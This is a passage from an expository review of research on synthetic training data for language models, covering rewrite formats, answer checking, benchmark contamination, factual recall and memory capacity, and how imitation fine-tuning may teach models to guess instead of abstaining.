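In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of form more directly. They had a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrite the same collection of educational web pages in many ways. They mixed each set of rewrites half and half with the original pages. For each mixture, they trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens and averaged its results over 12 tests.

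A model trained only on the original pages scored 11.8. Adding Wikipedia-style paraphrases raised the score to 13.1, and adding question-answer pairs raised it to 14.6. The best format, math word problems with step-by-step solutions, scored 15.3. These scores are low because the models are small and the scoring is strict, so they can't be compared with phi-4's. In a related set of repeated runs, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, which is small next to the difference between formats. All the rewrites started from the same pages, so new source material can't explain why some worked better.

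### From seed to checked sample

Developers can also select good synthetic samples, especially in subjects where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Much of the work in Phi-4's data pipeline, for example, is selecting and revising data.

Abdin and colleagues chose the seed passages with great care because they found that small errors in a seed could severely damage the documents derived from it.

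To make some seeds useful, a model searched books, scientific papers and code for chains of deduction, picked out the key steps, and turned them into questions with answers, even if the original text contained no explicit questions. According to Abdin and colleagues, training on these questions and answers can be far more effective than training on the original text, at least on academic benchmarks and their own internal ones.

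A model then turned the seeds into exercises and other texts and repeatedly revised its drafts against criteria for reasoning and factual accuracy.

Abdin and colleagues also worked backwards from existing code. A model read a piece of code, wrote the instructions a programmer might have received for it, and then tried to reproduce the code from those instructions. The researchers kept a pair of instructions and code only if the new code closely matched the original. They put the instructions first so that the student model would learn to write a program from a request.

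Finally, they validated samples where they could. Running code against tests catches errors regardless of what the model has learned. Self-revision is a weaker safeguard because a model that has learned something false may well repeat it when reviewing its own draft.

If this selection works, a student model can surpass its teacher because it learns from the teacher's best work rather than its average work. Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and MATH (80.4% to 74.6%). Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond copying, but the comparison also includes the effects of post-training. On the coding test HumanEval, phi-4 scored lower than GPT-4o (82.6% to 90.6%) even though code is the easiest material to check, so checking can't be the only thing that determines whether a student catches up.

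Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than generated ones. Rewriting human questions to get more of them helped, but less than the originals did. Synthetic text seems to help more in the solutions and explanations than in the questions.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a surprising amount of error in pretraining data did no obvious harm. They examined word problems written by six small models. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 got only 57% of its equations right, against 79% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's word problems contained no digits, and one in the resulting dataset asks who the architect Paul Revere Williams was. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites had a higher average score than those trained on Qwen's, 16.6 to 14.5, and scored about the same on GSM8K, 11.7 to 11.5. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the better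 average to the greater variety of SmolLM2's outputs. More than three quarters of Qwen's began with the same ten characters.

But this result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant for mathematics. The students could barely solve GSM8K problems, which left little room for a difference to appear. Better generators do seem to produce better mathematics data. When Niklaus and colleagues had larger and larger versions of Gemma 3 write the word problems, the students' GSM8K scores rose at every step, from 10.6 with a generator of 270 million parameters to 14.3 with one of 27 billion. The average over all tests stopped improving at 1 billion, though, mainly because scores on one reading test fell.

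### What a check on the final answer misses

A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong or irrelevant step. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, and the model has to work out how much more she needs. It correctly calculated that she had received $45. It then wrote that the money she needed was 100 × 2 = 200, calculated 100 / 2 = 50, and subtracted 45 to get the correct answer, 5. A program that checks only the answer accepts this solution, and a student model trained on it learns the pointless doubling as well.

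The harm from these spurious steps can outweigh the benefit of more data. When Setlur and colleagues kept adding correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, performance levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually got worse. To test the explanation, they made solutions that reached the correct answer but included steps that usually led the model to a wrong one. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had supplied the steps, and often produced more spurious steps of its own.

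Their remedy was to learn from failed solutions too. Let Q be the probability that the model reaches the right answer from a given point in a solution, which one can estimate by letting it finish many times. The value of a step is then

A = Q after the step − Q before the step.

A step with a low A is bad even if the solution recovered from it. For each failed solution, Setlur and colleagues found the step at which the chance of success was lowest, and trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the failed attempt up to that step. The gain equaled that from using eight times as much of the original synthetic data. Pairing correct and incorrect solutions without finding the bad step brought no improvement. These experiments used models that are now old, but the weakness of answer checking doesn't depend on the model's age.

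In post-training, Phi-4's developers used a similar method called pivotal token search, which looks for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. On one MATH problem, GPT-4o started with a 31% chance of success, and writing the word "negative" at a particular point made success likely. The search splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts until it isolates such tokens. Each one becomes a training pair with the same beginning and two possible next tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it.

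The tokens aren't always mistakes. In one algebra example, multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn was just as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. Training on such pairs therefore steers the model towards methods it uses more reliably. The search works only where the final answer can be checked, and Abdin and colleagues applied it to mathematics, code and various kinds of question answering.

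### Reasoning gains without new facts

Synthetic data can raise scores without supplying scientific facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles about invented people and situations, and the models got better at answering questions about the real world.

Programs generated the puzzles from templates and rules, without a language model. One type came with 25 short articles about fictional people, and the model had to name, for example, the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching. This meant finding the birdwatcher, then the friend, then the friend's nephew. The other types were arithmetic word problems, family trees, and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Because the programs built the puzzles, they could also supply the answers.

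Kabra and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 puzzles of each type. The model attempted each puzzle several times, a program scored its final answers, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. They then tested the models on five collections of multi-hop questions, which require combining information from several passages. Most of the collections draw on Wikipedia. They scored each answer by how closely it overlapped with the correct one.

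Training on each of the four types of puzzle improved results on the real questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved on its starting score by 56% to 131% after training on the fictional articles. Models also improved on a set of questions that people had rewritten so that remembered facts would not help. They wrote the correct intermediate answers more often, although training had rewarded only the final answer.

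Both the puzzles and the training method mattered. The table gives results on HotpotQA, one of the five collections, after training on arithmetic word problems. In the format-only run, the program rewarded the model only for marking its final answer in the required way.

| | Before training | Format only | Imitating worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
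| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Imitation raised both models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems to 77%, but the gain hardly carried over to HotpotQA. The gains from reinforcement learning did carry over for both models. That transfer is hard to attribute to the order or style of a teacher's text, because in reinforcement learning the models learned from their own attempts. The synthetic data contributed problems with answers that a program could check.

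Some of the gain came only from learning the format. Format training raised the larger Qwen3 model's HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of its total gain, although Kabra and colleagues conclude that this training did not help the Qwen3 models. An older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rose from 0.02 to 0.43 by learning the format alone. The smaller Qwen3 model is better evidence that the puzzles taught more than formatting, since its improvement was far larger than formatting can explain. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better than training on any of the puzzles.

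A model can therefore get better at reasoning without learning any new facts about the world. But the prompts in all of these tests included the passages needed to answer the question, so the experiment didn't measure recall. It doesn't show whether the models kept their existing knowledge after the training.

### Teaching to the test

On a sceptical reading, synthetic data raises scores by preparing models for the tests themselves. Most obviously, test questions or close paraphrases of them could have got into the training data. Less obviously, developers could be generating so many questions and worked answers in the style of the benchmarks that scores rise faster than ability.

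Phi-4's developers used new problems, from the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12 contests, to check whether the model scored well only because it had seen test questions in training. More than 150,000 students take these contests each year, and they are the first step for American students toward the Mathematical Olympiad. Abdin and colleagues had collected all of phi-4's training data before the contests took place, and they ran the test only after fixing the final model's settings. Averaged over 100 runs on the four tests, phi-4 outscored models of its own size and much larger ones. The developers put reasoning models such as Alibaba's QwQ, which averaged 124.5 out of 150 points, in a separate class because QwQ used four times as many tokens and had more than twice as many parameters.

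Microsoft ran this test itself, but the contest dates make it hard to explain the result by leaked questions. The result is less useful against the subtler objection that phi-4 scores well because it practised similar problems. The contest problems resemble those in MATH, and phi-4 had trained on tens of millions of questions and answers, so heavy practice on problems of this type would help with both. A model that can solve new competition problems after practising old ones does seem to have learned to solve competition problems, but this doesn't show that the same ability extends to tasks that look nothing like a test.

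Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the general quality of training data with what they call "benchmark-format alignment", and they acknowledge that their structured formats fall behind good web text on tests of common sense. The table gives some of their results. Rewrites make up half of the training text unless otherwise noted. DCLM is a different collection of web pages, the best of those they tried. A model wrote the Cosmopedia dataset from scratch instead of rewriting pages. SQuAD v2 consists of questions about a passage in the prompt, and ARC here is an easier set of school science questions than ARC-Challenge.

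| Training text | Average | ARC | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source pages only | 11.8 | 17.3 | 34.5 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| DCLM only | 13.8 | 15.3 | 42.6 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 | 19.5 | 42.9 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| Question-answer pairs | 14.6 | 21.6 | 51.7 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Word problems | 15.3 | 20.7 | 53.8 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 14.5 |
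| Tables with a question | 14.8 | 22.8 | 47.4 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| Tables, no web pages | 13.7 | 21.7 | 46.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Cosmopedia only | 10.3 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The study includes no experiment designed to separate the effects of quality and format, but the paraphrases allow a rough estimate. They are still prose, so they offer little practice at answering questions. On both ARC and SQuAD v2, paraphrases improved scores over the source pages by about half as much as question-answer pairs did. Perhaps half of the benefit of question-answer pairs therefore comes from cleaner or more varied text, and the other half from the format. Format also matters in mathematics, since GSM8K scores changed noticeably only when the rewrites were word problems. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gains, because the rewrites overlapped with the tests slightly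 less than the source pages did.

Most of the gap in common sense comes from a difference between two collections of web pages. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, all the mixed runs scored well below DCLM, but so did a run on the unrewritten source pages. Rewriting did cause a loss when Niklaus and colleagues left out the original pages altogether, and HellaSwag scores fell to between 6.1 and 7.0, depending on the format.

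The TriviaQA results don't fit a simple trade-off between reasoning and facts. Mixing in word problems or tables raised the trivia score above that of the source pages, whereas the model trained on Cosmopedia alone scored only 2.3. These are very small models, and the rewrites kept much of the content of real pages. But the contrast suggests that where the facts in a text come from matters more for trivia than whether a model wrote the text.

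### A contrary result on mathematics

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict all of this in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, where they report that synthetic data does the most damage to reasoning. They fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's reported accuracy on GSM8K fell from 24.1% with no synthetic data to 22.8% at a share of 20%, 19.3% at 30% and 14.2% at 50%. At a share of 30%, scores on factual question answering fell by 13% in relative terms, compared with 20% for mathematics.

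Du and colleagues' result could differ from the others because they trained each model on problems and solutions it had generated, without filtering them. A model that gets three quarters of grade-school problems wrong will write many wrong solutions. Phi-4's developers used a much stronger teacher and checked its output, and Setlur and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer. At most, then, the experiment shows that replacing good examples with a weak model's unchecked ones is harmful.

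The figures in Du and colleagues' study also contradict each other. GSM8K accuracy after one round of training with 30% synthetic data is 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another. The study ranks mathematics as the most sensitive task, but code fell further in its own results, by 22%. Its formula for a safe share of synthetic data gives about 16% for the largest model, while the text gives 27%. The paper lists no institution beyond an "Independent Research Collaboration" and gives only a Gmail address. That wouldn't matter if the results were consistent, but they aren't, so the study deserves very little weight.

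Niklaus and colleagues found no such limit at 30% in better-documented experiments. They varied the share of rewrites from 10% to 90% and got a higher average score than with DCLM at every level, with the best results between 60% and 80%. When the rewrites were word problems, the GSM8K score was 12.4 whether or not the training text included any original web pages.

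## Missing facts and limited memory as an explanation

The models that Microsoft trained without web pages scored up to 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA than phi-3-medium. The simplest explanation is that their training text left out many of the answers. The argument has four premises:

1. Many facts appear on only a few web pages.
2. A model that generates training text writes mostly about what its seeds and prompts bring up.
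3. Replacing web pages with such text therefore removes many rare facts.
4. A student model can't recall a fact that its training text never contained.

A student model may also lack the memory to store a fact that was in its training text. Developers can supply a missing fact by adding text, but if the model's memory is full, they need a larger model or less training text about other things.

### What generated text leaves out

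*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes three years of asking new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. For many rare facts, a model may have been trained on enough text to recognise the subject but not enough to give the details.

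Li used the idea to build a test of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some of the hardest name a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and ask for their field and a real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably answer these.

Li's question-writing process provides some evidence for the second premise. Li had GPT-5 generate candidates, using prompts that specified how common each fact should be and rotated through regions and subjects. About 82% of the candidates fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty the prompt specified. Li concludes that a model can't reliably write factual questions beyond its own knowledge, and took most of the harder ones from Wikidata and databases of researchers instead. This evidence comes from one generator writing short questions rather than textbooks. But someone generating physics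 exercises doesn't ask for obscure facts at all, so the result probably understates how much such text concentrates on common ones.

Seeding the generator with passages gets around the limits of its knowledge, but the facts in the training data then depend on which passages are chosen. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, using seed passages that contain only about 80 million tokens. For some 40,000 of the articles, the developers used only the opening summary, so facts further down the page never became seeds. They acknowledge that the seeds put a "hard ceiling" on their models' knowledge, and the models lag on tests of broad web knowledge. Repeatedly training new models on the previous model's output could narrow the range of facts further.

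The third premise fits the phi-4 results and the very low trivia score that Niklaus and colleagues measured after training on Cosmopedia, which a model wrote from scratch. But neither comparison traces individual facts from the web pages to the answers. A direct test would search each training set for the answer to every trivia question and check whether the model lost mainly the answers missing from its training set. Without such a test, missing facts remain the most likely cause of much of the loss, but their share is unknown.

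### How many exposures and wordings a fact needs

A fact can appear many times in the training text and still be missing from the model's answers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this with 100,000 invented people. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, giving their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

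They varied how many versions of each biography the models read. The table gives the models' accuracy when asked about people whose questions were not in the training data.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
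| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

Repeating a single version more often didn't help. A larger model trained for 1,350 passes over the same biographies could reproduce them almost perfectly but still answered hardly any of the questions.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time before the words just preceding the employer's name, and nearly 100% of the time at those words. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences, roughly as "the person born on this date who studied at this university works here". A question gives only the person's name, so the model couldn't use that link. When the model had trained on five shuffled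 versions, the classifiers could identify nearly all six attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

Phi-4's experimental models went through their synthetic data more than 20 times, which repeated the same text without adding new wordings. If an exercise mentioned a fact only once, the model may have learned to complete the exercise without learning to answer a question about the fact.

But the same experiment also supports using synthetic data. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, and note that a small model can do this without knowing the facts. They also found that including questions and answers in pretraining helps. When questions about half of the people made up 80% of the entries, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though it had read only one version of each biography. Much synthetic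 data consists of questions and answers, so it might also help a model recall facts that it read on ordinary web pages.

Whether synthetic data helps or harms recall should therefore depend on whether the generator restates a fact in several ways, mentions it once or drops it. That would explain why web rewrites recovered about half of the trivia loss in the 13-billion-parameter phi-4 experiments. But SYNTH's developers found that one large model produced a narrow range of phrasings even when they rotated its instructions, so they trained a separate model to write queries under randomly chosen constraints, such as type, style and language.

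The exact percentages won't carry over to large models and real text, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models had fewer than a billion parameters and nearly all of the invented attributes were independent of one another. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewriting some people's biographies improved the answers about other people. A model that has read many accounts of famous people may therefore need fewer wordings of each fact to learn about an obscure person.

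### Facts that appear only once

Missing facts lower recall, but that alone does not show that they produce false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model must invent statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 independent posts, each describing someone's lunch, and 200 of the lunches appear in only one post. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items seen only once. Here, about 20% of further posts would describe a lunch that doesn't appear in the first 1,000 posts.

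Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, at that same rate in the kind of text it learned from. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches that it hasn't seen. It has no way to tell which of these took place, and there are vastly more lunches that didn't happen than lunches that did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. In general,

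hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The model doesn't necessarily get the once-seen facts wrong. The bound also can't be improved much, since Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that hallucinates at no more than this rate, though that model is useless for any other purpose.

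The theorem assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen fact follows from the seen ones. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, for instance, because a model can learn the rules. The original version also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt.

OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". Let S be the share of training examples that answer a question appearing only once, N the number of examples, M the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ the miscalibration. With at least 99% probability, the error rate E satisfies

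E ≥ S − 2/M − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers. If S is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero, the model must answer at least 19% of such questions wrongly. If N is only a million, that minimum falls to about 8%. OpenAI's simplified claim that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays when S is 20% holds approximately for very large training sets.

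The theorem doesn't predict that synthetic data increases hallucination. If a corpus states every fact a hundred times, no fact appears only once, so S is zero and the theorem sets no minimum on hallucination. But a low S doesn't show that a synthetic corpus is safe or will make a model more truthful. The theorem concerns questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and users and trivia tests also ask about facts that the generator left out. OpenAI notes that error rates may be higher when the questions in use differ from those in training.

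The count can also mislead, because the Good–Turing estimate requires independent samples. If a generator restates a fact from one web page a hundred times, the developer has still sampled that fact only once. Restating the fact, or training on the corpus twenty times, may well help the model learn it, but neither adds other facts to the corpus. To estimate what a synthetic corpus leaves out, a developer would have to count the independent sources behind each fact rather than the sentences that state it.

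The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable after post-training. OpenAI gives the example of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Post-training can likewise reduce a model's false statements while making it less calibrated.

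The theorem does not cover some common hallucinations. For example, models often invent references to books and articles, even though most real references appear in many places, including citations, indexes and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to do this and suggest limited memory as one possible cause.

### How much a model can remember

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated this memory in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Their invented people have 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date takes about 16 bits. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million of these people and calculated the least information a model must have stored to predict the attributes as accurately as it did. They then divided that amount by the number of parameters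 to get bits per parameter.

Models of many sizes and shapes could store about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a birth date takes up about eight parameters. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues used a different method, training models on random strings, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li cites both estimates.

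At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, though they base this on a rough word count. Phi-4 has twice as many parameters. Individual facts also take little storage. Phi-3's developers removed some football results to save capacity, but if each team scores between zero and five goals, there are only 36 possible results, and storing one takes about 5 bits, or fewer than three parameters. Removing results frees much memory only if there are a great many of them.

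Exposure seems to be the tighter limit. Phi-4 trained on its filtered web pages little more than once and on its synthetic data about 14 times, so a fact that appears only once in either source gets far fewer than 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li's figures don't show how much of such a fact a model of phi-4's size would retain.

Other text in the training mixture also affects how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture with seven tokens of low-value junk for every useful one. When the models saw each useful fact 100 times, their capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than without the junk. More exposures reduced the loss, but even after 1,000, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than that of a model that had seen the facts 100 times without junk.

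This result could favour curated synthetic data, and *It's All Training* cites it as a reason for building SYNTH from selected articles. If most web pages are junk, replacing them with dense, accurate text should leave a model with more usable knowledge. But what counts as junk depends on the test. A page of football results may help a model on TriviaQA but does nothing for its MATH score, while algebra exercises do the reverse. Synthetic reasoning text might therefore crowd out trivia, just as junk crowded out useful biographies. Neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor the phi-4 developers tested this.

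Marking useful text can also reduce the damage, without discarding web pages. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of all the useful text, the loss of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare the token to a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each passage. The model learned by itself which sources to prioritize when memorizing facts.

Capacity also helps explain why small models recall less than large ones. Li tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers and found that accuracy on the obscurity test rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91). For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the number in use.

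Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy on Li's test rose by less than 2 points a year at a given model size, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 15 points a year if factual recall had followed the trend on common reasoning benchmarks, where newer models match much larger old ones. Developers used more and more synthetic data over this period, yet newer models did no worse on Li's test than old ones of the same size. This is indirect evidence that synthetic data doesn't generally cause a large loss of recall, though improvements elsewhere in training could have offset a loss.

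This evidence has limits. Li's size estimates for individual models can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so a particular model could still recall unusually little for its size. Li also discarded questions that a less capable reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions but probably makes the relationship between size and recall look neater than it is. Refusals also count as failures to answer, so a cautious model can appear to know much less than it does.

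### How lost facts turn into errors

An invented example shows how far missing facts can account for extra hallucinations. Two models are tested on the same 1,000 questions about rare facts. Model A has learned the answers to 300 of them, and model B, whose training text omitted more rare facts, has learned 150. Each model answers those questions correctly, abstains on 10% of the rest, and guesses wrongly on the others. In the last column, B has learned the same 150 answers but abstains on half of the remaining questions.

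| | Model A | Model B | Model B, abstaining on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Abstained | 70 | 85 | 425 |
| Wrong | 630 | 765 | 425 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | 32% | 16% | 26% |

Losing 150 facts gives B 135 more wrong answers than A, and only half as many of B's attempted answers are correct. But B is no more likely than A to invent an answer when it doesn't know one, since both guess on 90% of the questions they can't answer.

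The extra errors also depend on how often a model guesses. If B abstained on about 26% of what it doesn't know, it would make no more errors than A. If it abstained on 50%, it would make 425 errors, about a third fewer than A, despite knowing half as much. A model trained on a narrow corpus can abstain often. SYNTH's largest model declined to describe most of the subjects that its seeds hadn't covered. Missing facts therefore explain lost recall and some of the extra errors, but not why a model answers when it doesn't know.

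## Learning to answer without knowing

A model may answer when it could decline because of how it was trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at Berkeley, John Schulman (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that training a model to reproduce good answers also trains it to make answers up. If he is right, synthetic data could raise a student's conditional hallucination rate even when every sentence in it is true.

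### Schulman's argument

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set the argument out at length, with some additions. It has five steps:

1. After pretraining, a model holds some facts and lacks others.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce an answer that someone else wrote.
3. The writer, whether a person or a teacher model, doesn't know which facts the student holds, so some answers contain facts that it lacks.
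4. Training makes those answers more probable anyway. The student may just memorise them, which does little harm. But developers want it to generalise, and the general lesson of such examples is to give a specific answer without knowing it.
5. When a user asks something the student doesn't know, it produces an answer of the right form, such as a plausible name or date.

Goldberg applied this to open models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student has not learned, the student learns to guess, and if the teacher declines to answer a question the student could have answered, the student learns to withhold facts.

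Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already made a similar argument in terms of probability. Suppose a teacher knows everyone's birthday and always states it. A student that has never read someone's birthday can best predict the teacher's reply by spreading its probability over 365 dates and giving none to "I don't know", because the teacher never says that. The student then states one of the dates as confidently as the teacher would, and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Imitating the teacher more closely would not help, because the student already does so as well as its knowledge allows.

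Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. A model that never says "I don't know" never receives the score for abstaining, so developers may have to teach it the phrase before reinforcement learning begins.

### Does web text teach the same habit?

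Two readers of Goldberg's essay doubted the fourth step. They argued that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters is essentially more pretraining, so it can add the missing fact. Ordinary web text is also full of facts that a model lacks when it first trains on them, and one reader assumed everyone agreed that pretraining doesn't teach models to lie.

That last assumption is too favourable to pretraining, because Kalai and Vempala's theorem shows that a pretrained model can produce false specifics even if all its training text is true. But web text and question-and-answer data differ in what follows a question. Goldberg notes that a pretrained model may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark about why the question is important, since all of these occur in ordinary text. In question-and-answer data, an answer follows every question, so training on it teaches a model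 to answer, in addition to whatever facts the answers contain.

Web text differs from synthetic data only in degree. People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply, so web text also underrepresents how often people don't know an answer.

Another commenter, eminorhan, pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT, an earlier set of models trained to follow instructions. In a chart from that work, supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucinations, and the models with further reinforcement learning hallucinated more than those without it. Someone else replied that supervised fine-tuning had this advantage only in the largest model. The chart is a good reason not to treat supervised training as harmful in general, but Goldberg's argument is narrower. It concerns questions that a model answers from memory, and Goldberg considers supervised training very effective for tasks such as summarising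 a supplied text.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is an early study of what student models learn from a stronger teacher. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online or researchers had collected. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

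The student models copied the style more successfully than the facts. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the answers from LLaMA, Meta's base model, and in 98% after fine-tuning. One student model explained a reinforcement-learning method in ChatGPT's tidy format, with an introduction, a list and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues also built a narrower dataset. They gave ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and had it generate 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table gives the students' accuracy on Natural Questions, on which ChatGPT itself scored 31.

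| | Before fine-tuning | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Accuracy rose after training on the targeted data, even though Schulman's argument seems to warn most against this kind of data, which paired thousands of factual questions with short answers from a teacher that knew more than the student. The rise doesn't refute the argument, because a student that learns to answer every question briefly may give both more right answers and more wrong ones, and the study didn't count abstentions. The fall after broad training doesn't confirm the argument either. Gudibande and colleagues attribute that fall to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. They repeat Schulman's warning about new facts in their discussion, but their experiments don't test it.

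### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already held, they first put each question to the model with ten different sets of example questions, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. One such fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County.

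They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on test questions the larger their share had been. A linear fit summarises the pattern:

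accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. Replacing a fully learned dataset of known facts with one of unknown facts would lower test accuracy by 15.6 points.

Most of the lost accuracy was on facts the model had previously recalled reliably. After training on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of the easiest test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from that data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without relying on its existing knowledge.

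In another run, they kept the same questions but replaced the answers to the unknown ones, which made up half of the dataset, with "I don't know". The table converts their results into shares of all test questions.

| Answer given for unknown facts | Passes | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 100% |
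| The true answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 35% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% | 32% |

This is good evidence that the answers used in fine-tuning determine whether a model guesses. The model attempted every test question when all its fine-tuning examples had true answers. When half of them had "I don't know" instead, it made fewer than half as many errors, but its score for correct answers fell by four to seven points. Kang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in its training data.

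The main experiment supports Schulman less strongly. The models trained on true answers attempted every question at the early stopping point, so their conditional rate could not rise. A habit of guessing at unknown answers also doesn't explain why a model would forget nearly half of what it knew best.

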